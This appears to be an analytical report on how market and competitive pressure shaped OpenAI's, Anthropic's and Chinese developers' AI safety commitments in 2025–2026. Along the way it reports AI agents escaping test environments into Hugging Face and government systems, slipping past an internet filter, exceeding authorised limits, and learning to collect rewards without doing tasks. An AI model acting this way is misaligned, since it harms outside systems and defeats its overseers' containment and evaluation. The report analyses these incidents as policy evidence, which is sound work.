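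Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it feared that competition would force the choice on it later, so the episode is not evidence that a rival had already forced the company to release something dangerous.

Anthropic also had reasons other than competition. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) writes that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also blames a political climate hostile to regulation. Some safeguards for later models may be impossible for any company to build alone, even one without rivals. The research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible", and thinks that reaching it would probably require help from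 national security agencies.

People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, makes the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had firmly promised to pause.

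The main change is that Anthropic now plans for weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it planned for strong safeguards and allowed itself to weaken them if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund stress that it has not lowered any protection already in place. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they think dropping its pledge to do so makes it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken them.

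Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, under which the company will delay a model in two situations. Both concern models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it cannot make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. That delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The company will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have good safeguards that it cannot yet match. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case where race models predict the least caution.

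In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments, though he prefers an open admission to a promise that Anthropic would quietly break. Williams and Freund argue that the old pledge gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict rule can therefore give a company a commercial reason to interpret its own test results generously.

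This case provides the clearest evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself gives competition as a reason. It is much less clear that profit did so. Anthropic comes closest to admitting this when it writes in the policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It gives this as a reason to publish safety goals, so that the work gets enough staff and money.

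### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, days after the Financial Times report. A clause in the new version lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another developer releases a model with those capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Swan writes that OpenAI would consider releasing a model rated "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. This makes the clause sound looser than it is, because OpenAI may weaken its safeguards under those conditions but not abandon them.

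The reasoning behind the clause makes sense for a single company. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, anyone who wanted that help could download the model, and OpenAI might argue that its own strict safeguards no longer prevented much harm. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the others. Each would have to stay more protective than that developer, though the clause does not specify by how much. The clause also does not distinguish between American and foreign rivals, so a careless release in China could lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

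Rivals also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other developers' models, among other factors. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the decision. The company could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival without invoking the clause.

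The clause appears to have remained in force until at least September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the framework's threshold for critical hacking ability to a new model and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the clause.

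The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Some cuts to safety frameworks have no obvious commercial cause. In its 2025 update, OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a risk category. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that many of the risks needed solutions across society. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its policy in 2026 without explanation, according to Williams and Freund, who suggest it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Either change might have saved work, but that is not evidence that saving work was the motive.

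### The judgement of two former directors

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. The board could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to make money for investors. In November 2023, they and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Toner and McCauley left the board. In an article for The Economist in May 2024, they concluded from this experience that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments had to regulate AI companies.

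OpenAI's case shows how a company's formal structure can fail. Its board had the legal authority to overrule commercial interests, but the company could not function without its staff and relied heavily on Microsoft's money and computers. Amodei credits the market for staff with spreading good safety practices, but here it weakened the board's position. Many employees also held stakes whose value depended on the company's survival.

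The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner and McCauley were also on the losing side of the dispute. Their experience supports the claim that a board may be unable to remove a commercially successful chief executive, but it does not establish that OpenAI would have tested its models for longer if they had won.

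### Separating profit from other causes

Rivalry can make a developer careless even without a profit motive, as in the race models, so a charity might also drop a pledge to pause for the reasons Anthropic gives. To blame profit in particular, one would have to show that the developer would have been more careful with less money at stake.

Commercial pressure is hard to identify when a company says it must stay at the frontier for its mission. Anthropic argues that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it fell behind. Selling models pays for that research, so the same decision usually serves both mission and profit. The two conflict when a company could withhold a model from customers but keep using it for safety research, since waiting would then reduce revenue but barely slow the research. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at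 many points" to serve its mission. thezvi, who quotes the claim, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. A full record of such choices, including the sums involved and the cases where Anthropic chose revenue over its mission, would be better evidence than either man's impression.

Competition with China may be a reason to limit a long pause, since Amodei thinks American companies cannot safely slow down by more than their lead. But it doesn't explain short safety tests well. If Chinese developers are at least four months behind, an American company could give its testers another two weeks and still be ahead. The pressure to launch by a certain date more likely comes from American rivals that might release a comparable model the same month. If China were the main concern, developers would rush testing when Chinese models came close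 to matching theirs, and a launch by Google would have little effect on OpenAI's schedule.

In December 2025, Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products to respond, according to Qi. Qi does not say that safety work lost any of those resources. Internal launch calendars could help show whether competition cuts into safety testing. If planned testing periods repeatedly shrank just after a rival announced a model, but not at other times, competition would be the likely cause.

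Researchers could check OpenAI's argument that automation made long tests unnecessary. They could give testers several months with models that the company released after short tests, and count the serious dangers that the original testers missed. The argument would be supported if they found few. If they found many, that would show that OpenAI had given up knowledge of its models' dangers to release them sooner, though not whether it did so for money or for some other reason.

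Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offers a possible test of shareholder pressure, because the company gained public investors while its competitors stayed much the same. One could compare how long it tests models before and after. The early evidence does not suggest a rush. Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model 11 days after the listing, and its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But this is only one company, and the year's serious safety incidents may have changed its behaviour more than the listing did.

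A better comparison would be a frontier developer with close rivals but no customers or investors, such as a state-run laboratory. If it also shortened its tests whenever a rival caught up, rivalry alone could explain what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. If it didn't, there would be a much stronger case that the pursuit of profit was responsible.

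## Where has commercial interest made Western labs more careful?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, delayed new models and kept their models' strongest hacking abilities from most customers, even though they expected to earn money from this work. If market pressure restrains Western developers at all, it should have played some part in these decisions.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

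The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a safety test, as Axios reported at the time. OpenAI's agents, models that can carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, were taking a test of how well they could attack software when they got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Tom's Hardware reports that they also compromised Australian and Canadian government systems.

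OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI said it took these steps because its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of its models' abilities, and it needed time to get them there.

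OpenAI writes that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it does not give a total. Monitoring continues to take about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Outside experts estimate that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is very little for a company of this kind. Its rival Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The income lost by releasing models later could be much larger, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate it. Work on products for customers continued during the pause.

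OpenAI had a separate reason to delay Astra, its next flagship model. Early tests suggested that it might have what the company calls a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing its own model because of such concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government does not appear to have ordered the delay.

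In September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to people defending computer systems. It warned that for everyone else, its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

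Some of the safety work also made Astra a better product. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and left other systems exposed as decoys. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the decoys in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, but Astra never did. A business that lets an agent work on its computers would prefer Astra, so OpenAI could expect to recover part of the cost of the delay from its customers.

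OpenAI held back again in September, when it paused other tool-using work on its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, it did so after an agent in a training run slipped past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving a model so close to its release probably costs more than a two-week pause. But customers would also dislike a model that exceeds its authority, so a company that cared only about sales might have done the same.

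### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test.

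According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks. It said it needed to fix weak containment and monitoring, but it also blamed the models' willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic does not say what the pauses cost or whether they delayed a release. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong forum post, judged the training pause smaller than OpenAI's.

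Anthropic had made larger sacrifices in the spring, before these incidents came to light. In April, it announced that it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work.

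Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this security work. A thief who copied the parameters of its Mythos model would take something the company had spent a great deal to make, and it could lose contracts if customer data leaked. Anthropic says that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its engineers reduced the number of accounts with access to the parameters or customer data, and set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

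But the effort largely missed safety evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. This is roughly what we would expect if developers are most careful about harm to themselves. Anthropic would suffer if its model's parameters were stolen, while a model that escaped from a contractor's test would mainly hurt people outside the company. The gap may also have been an ordinary oversight, since Anthropic did monitor some high-risk evaluations as they ran.

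Anthropic also slowed its training that spring. In February, it undid three days of training on an early version of Mythos after the model learned to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use because they had faults, such as broken tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating.

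The problem arose partly because Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. The company suspects that the remaining faults contributed to its summer incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the models Anthropic sells did nothing as severe.

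A model that cheats on its tasks is also a poor product, so the freeze protected sales as well as safety. This work gave Anthropic no warning of the incidents that followed. In its later assessment of them, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### What customers asked for

A 2026 privacy dispute is direct evidence that customers can change a safeguard. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it introduced a data retention policy that let it look for misuse, such as attempts to hack another company. Anthropic revised the policy after business customers objected to how it would store and review their information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The dispute may have hurt sales, since Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth that summer.

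Anthropic announced a replacement on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the records will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's systems can still search them for signs of misuse. More than 100 customers helped design the system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that they included every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It also notes that these large buyers chose to take part and do not represent the whole market. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

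These customers wanted confidentiality, and they got it partly by limiting what Anthropic can see. Its employees will no longer review suspicious activity themselves. That is reasonable if a bank is looking for a dishonest employee, but less so if the customer itself is misusing the model. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic will also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any data retention. Customers made the safeguard less intrusive, but Anthropic kept automatic detection in the final design.

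Large customers could use the same power to demand more safety. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two of them provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so either could make demands that the company would find hard to refuse. If one of them had refused to buy a model until Anthropic tested it for longer, or had made such tests a condition of its contract, that would be good evidence that the market encourages restraint. The dispute over data retention is not evidence of either, and neither is Anthropic's warning to investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, because the Pentagon dispute concerns military use.

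### Investors, insurers and lawsuits

On October 26, Anthropic published its S-1, the document American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. It is the best available evidence of how a frontier developer expects safety failures to cost it money. Anthropic warns that managing safety risks badly could hurt its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warns that it may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as The New Republic quotes it. These risks give Anthropic a purely commercial reason to test its models before release.

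An accident at another company could hurt Anthropic, however careful Anthropic is. The filing warns that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring stricter regulation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The fear is of an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

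The filing also shows how caution could lose Anthropic money. The company tells investors that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster than it does, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, which supports Dean Ball's argument that developers earn much of their money soon after a release. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however well the business does, so a long pause would leave it paying for computers that were earning less.

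Companies write these warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves if investors later complain that they weren't told about a risk. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings, says that long lists of risks are common. A warning that accidents could be expensive is therefore weak evidence that concern about the expense caused a pause.

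A prospectus also describes harm from the investor's point of view. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus for the public. The two documents would differ most for accidents where the company bears only a small share of the harm. For example, if a model could help criminals shut down a city's hospitals, investors would want to know about possible lawsuits and lost sales, while residents would want to know how likely such an attack was and how many people might die.

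Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. CBS News adds that insurers may also lack the expertise to cover it, because they have little experience of such risks. An insurer that will not cover a catastrophe has no financial reason to inspect a developer's precautions against it. Insurers could still encourage care over smaller losses, but Anthropic's warning suggests that they do little to restrain developers where the danger is greatest.

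Anthropic also expects that people harmed by its models might sue. The risk of lawsuits could have encouraged both companies to act quickly after their models broke into other organisations' computers. But in explaining its August pauses, neither company cited a lawsuit, an insurer, an investor or a lost contract as a reason. Such motives are still possible, since companies rarely disclose their legal worries.

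Public shareholders cannot have forced the August pauses by passing resolutions, because neither company had public shareholders at the time. Anthropic's new shareholders will not be able to force a pause this way either, because its founders keep control through a special class of share. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), ordinary shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. They can still sell their shares, which would lower the price and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. That threat is weak for now, because the company has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's calculation.

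The planned listing could still have influenced Anthropic in August. The company had filed a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1, almost two months before it disclosed its incidents, so it knew that investors would soon judge its response. Another break-in could have disrupted the share sale. But investors also wanted growth. Yeni Şafak reports that estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by late October, and attributes investors' waning enthusiasm to slower growth and cheaper competitors.

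OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public, but it seems to have paused more of its training than Anthropic did. A lab therefore did not need to be planning to go public that same year to show restraint, though OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reputation for a later listing.

### Staff, officials and alarm

Employees also wanted more care. Anthropic reports that many of its staff and some of its senior leaders signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, a July 2026 call for companies to coordinate the speed of AI development. If managers listened because they feared losing researchers, the pressure came from the market for staff, but the market had little influence if they listened because they agreed. The senior leaders' signatures suggest at least some agreement. Because the letter called for coordination, it does not explain why either company paused alone.

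Governments may also have influenced the August pauses. Reuters reported at the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The report came weeks after the pauses, but companies can learn of an investigation before the public does. The companies might also have hoped that visible restraint would prevent stricter laws, which is a partly commercial motive because new laws could limit what they sell.

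The companies themselves describe something closer to alarm, because their models had done things nobody asked them to do during tests meant to make them safer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Both companies' decisions fit this argument, since they paused training and internal work, which their customers never see.

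Publicity makes it hard to separate safety motives from commercial ones. The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI reason to think that waiting would reduce the risk of an accident by more than it had believed. The break-in also drew the attention of journalists, officials and customers to the company. They would be less forgiving next time, so OpenAI would bear a larger share of any further harm. Concerns about safety and about sales would therefore both have been reasons to pause that week.

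### Do safety warnings protect market position?

Some critics think the companies' warnings about AI serve their own interests. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to call for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones on price. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but in July both were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

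Safety rules could burden these competitors more than the companies that propose them. A law might, for example, require every developer to monitor how people use its most capable models. OpenAI already does much of this. A developer that publishes open weights could not comply, because people run copies on their own computers. The law might still be good, but it would also remove some of OpenAI's cheapest competition.

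That competition is serious. Yeni Şafak reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of what customers spent there, so it had a lot of income to lose.

Loke believes the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute also does not think their warnings are simply dishonest. His main objection is to letting the companies decide together what counts as safe, which he says could create a "safety cartel". He prefers rules like those in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

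The warnings can be true even if they are convenient. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, points out that people already modify open-weight models to stop them refusing harmful requests, and that misuse of the modified copies is hard to prevent once they are public.

The companies restrained themselves as well as asking for rules, which is the strongest evidence against a purely commercial motive, such as a wish to hinder Moonshot. Rules can burden every company, but a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. If open-weight models are only about four months behind, OpenAI's two-week training pause may have used up more than a tenth of its lead. Withholding Mythos from the public also meant giving up potential sales.

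This reply has limits, because the companies have not published how much revenue they gave up. The sacrifices could also be partly an investment, since holding back a model because it is too good at hacking signals to customers that it is very capable, and restraint makes a company more persuasive when it asks governments for rules.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. This is some evidence that talk of danger is not mainly a sales technique, because if it were, Anthropic should have used it freely when it had shares to sell. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later, with its shares already trading, the company announced the six-week delay to its next model.

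### Care before and after the break-ins

Most of the year's costly restraint came after the Hugging Face break-in, including both of OpenAI's pauses, its delay of Astra and Anthropic's August measures. Market pressure had existed for years by then. In June, customers, investors and courts could already have punished a serious accident, but OpenAI still monitored only part of its models' tool use, and Anthropic largely relied on a single layer of protection in its hacking tests. Any restraint from commercial interest was too weak to make these companies take precautions that they later adopted within weeks of an accident.

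Anthropic's decisions in the spring are better evidence that a company can act before a scandal. Commercial interest probably contributed most to the security work, which protected the company's own property and its customers' data. It explains the withholding of Mythos less well, because most victims of misuse would have been outsiders, though Anthropic would have faced some of the blame. The companies' public statements and Anthropic's S-1 are not enough to estimate, even roughly, how much of OpenAI's pauses was due to money and how much to fear of what the models might do next.

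## Do leading developers in authoritarian states face market pressure?

China's leading developers depend on paying customers and private investors, and several lose a lot of money. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, lost 2.07 billion yuan (about $310 million) in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million), according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's revenue on an average day in the third quarter was higher than Z.ai's for that half-year. A company in Z.ai's position can't ignore its customers or its investors. State-run developers face less pressure from either, but none of the well-known ones appears to be close to the frontier.

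### Who owns and pays for the developers

The table covers the main Chinese developers, with one from Russia and three from the Gulf for comparison.

| Developer | Main owners | Main sources of money | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Online shopping, cloud computing | State-steered |
| Tencent | Public shareholders | Games, advertising, payments | State-steered |
| ByteDance | Founders, staff, international investors | Advertising on Douyin and TikTok | State-steered |
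| Baidu | Public shareholders | Search advertising, cloud computing | State-steered |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, with minority stakes for companies and state investors | The founder's hedge fund, then outside investors | State-steered |
| Moonshot AI | Founders, Alibaba, Tencent, other investors | Investors, sales of model access | State-steered |
| Z.ai | Founders, public shareholders, Alibaba, Tencent, local government funds | Investors, sales of model access | State-steered |
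| MiniMax | Founders, public shareholders | Investors, consumer apps, sales of model access | State-steered |
| StepFun | Founders, private investors, Shanghai state funds | Investors | State-steered |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | Public funding | State-run |
| Sber (Russia) | The Russian state, with a minority of public shareholders | Banking | State-run |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | Abu Dhabi's government | Public funding | State-run |
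| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Investors including an Abu Dhabi state fund and Microsoft | Data centres, technology contracts | State-steered, with close ties to the ruling family |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | The Saudi sovereign wealth fund | State investment | State-run |

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu make their profits outside AI, so they can lose money on AI for years. A rich parent company protects an AI team from market pressure much as a government would, as Google does for its AI researchers. The smaller companies have no rich parent to protect them this way.

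State money is common among the smaller companies, but rarely their main source of funding. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, which later raised money from Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds. The Edge Singapore reports that this backing helped the company win contracts from state-owned companies. The founders and their partners still controlled about a third of the shares before Z.ai listed in Hong Kong.

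### DeepSeek and its investors

DeepSeek comes closest to answering to no shareholders, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, arranged this rather than the government. He funded the company from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan of his own. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* reports that outside investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes and cannot sell for five years. Only the government's national AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) reports that Liang had repeatedly told investors he remained committed to artificial general intelligence.

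A second round that autumn raised as much as 105.5 billion yuan. More than a fifth came from state investors, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, though other state investors stayed out because of the unusual structure. The new investors' partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, so its state investors hold about 3.5% of the company, in addition to the national fund's own stake. ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* puts Liang's holding at about 67%, just over the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires for major changes, so the national fund cannot outvote him.

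Liang could dictate these terms because so many investors wanted to buy. World Journal reports that the investors had almost no room to negotiate and received little information.

DeepSeek had to compete for staff even though its owner was patient. According to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026), Liang first sought outside money to offer employees shares, after rivals began hiring his researchers. One of them, Luo Fuli, left to lead a model team at the phone maker Xiaomi. ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also needed to pay for more computing power. Shares help keep researchers, but they also give them a personal interest in the company's value, which could make them less willing to support a costly delay.

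DeepSeek may lose some of its freedom from investors because it is preparing to sell shares to the public in Shanghai. As a private company, it has no routine duty to disclose anything, but a listing would require regular reports and create a share price that could fall when something goes wrong.

### Price competition

DeepSeek's willingness to give up short-term profit increases the market pressure on its rivals. It made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, which left the model's output about 35 times cheaper than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. When it released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* describes a widely shared chart with a "DeepSeek death zone", where competitors will struggle to survive unless they beat DeepSeek on performance or price,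 neither of which they can do by testing their models more thoroughly.

Z.ai has become more exposed to this competition. In 2024, it earned about 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. This work was profitable, and the customers were often large institutions that were unlikely to switch suppliers quickly. By the first half of 2026, 86.5% of its revenue came from its online platform, where customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. Over the preceding year, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from 50% to 26.4%, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*.

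Growth has been fast enough to keep investors interested. Z.ai said that its annual recurring revenue had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August. If that figure is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, Z.ai earned almost as much in August as in the whole first half of the year. MiniMax's revenue rose 283% to $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, but The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that MiniMax's adjusted net loss more than doubled.

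Losses on this scale drove both companies to the stock market. Z.ai raised $552 million when it listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. MiniMax listed there the same month. Stockopedia explains that both companies sold shares unusually early because tension between China and the United States had reduced the supply of venture capital. A developer that could rely on the government for money would have had less reason to list so early.

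Z.ai's shares closed at HK$130.60 on their first day of trading, rose to a record HK$2,980 in June after the company released GLM-5.2, and had dropped to HK$1,195 by the end of August. Such swings encourage managers to release better models quickly. It is less clear how investors would react to a serious accident. Before its listing, MiniMax warned investors that flaws or misuse could damage its reputation, lead to lawsuits or cause the authorities to restrict its products. Anthropic gave its investors similar warnings, and both companies' warnings may be little more than legal routine.

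Price competition could reduce safety testing in two ways. A company with thin margins has less money for testing, and a company whose model will soon face a cheaper rival loses more by delaying its release. There is no direct evidence that price cuts have shortened tests in China. But Dean Ball described the same incentive to release quickly for American developers, and it is probably at least as strong where rivals undercut each other every few months.

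### Why companies give models away

Chinese companies publish open weights largely for commercial reasons. A developer that few foreigners have heard of can win users by letting them download its model for free, then try to sell them something else. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this strategy. Alibaba hopes that people who use its free Qwen models will rent its cloud computers. When Singapore's national AI programme built its main language model on Qwen, for example, Alibaba gained a chance to sell cloud services across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with other companies that install and run their models.

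The strategy has won many users. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than American developers. But downloads bring in no money by themselves, and a permissive licence lets another company sell access to the same model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires a product to display the model's name if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

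Once some developers give their models away, others find it hard to keep charging for theirs. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal to competitive pressure. They also mention a less commercial motive, which is that researchers gain credibility among their peers abroad when others can examine and build on their work.

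The government also encourages open release. Its 2017 AI plan endorsed open source, and Chinese diplomats contrast free models with American export controls. Meinhardt and colleagues think this support has mattered a great deal but has come mostly through favorable conditions rather than direct subsidies. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous.

Open release is probably the riskiest thing that Chinese developers routinely do. If they publish weights mainly to win customers, then market pressure is part of the danger, which complicates the worry that developers who escape it will be less safe. Officials could even become more cautious than the developers. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that a major accident or a threat to national security might lead the government to restrict open weights quickly.

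### Chips for customers or for tests

While some developers were cutting prices in the price war, Z.ai and MiniMax raised theirs because demand was strong and they lacked computing power, according to Caixin Global (2026). Z.ai admits that shortages at busy times have affected the quality of its service. American export controls are partly to blame for the shortage of advanced chips. Since January 2025, Z.ai has been on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell it.

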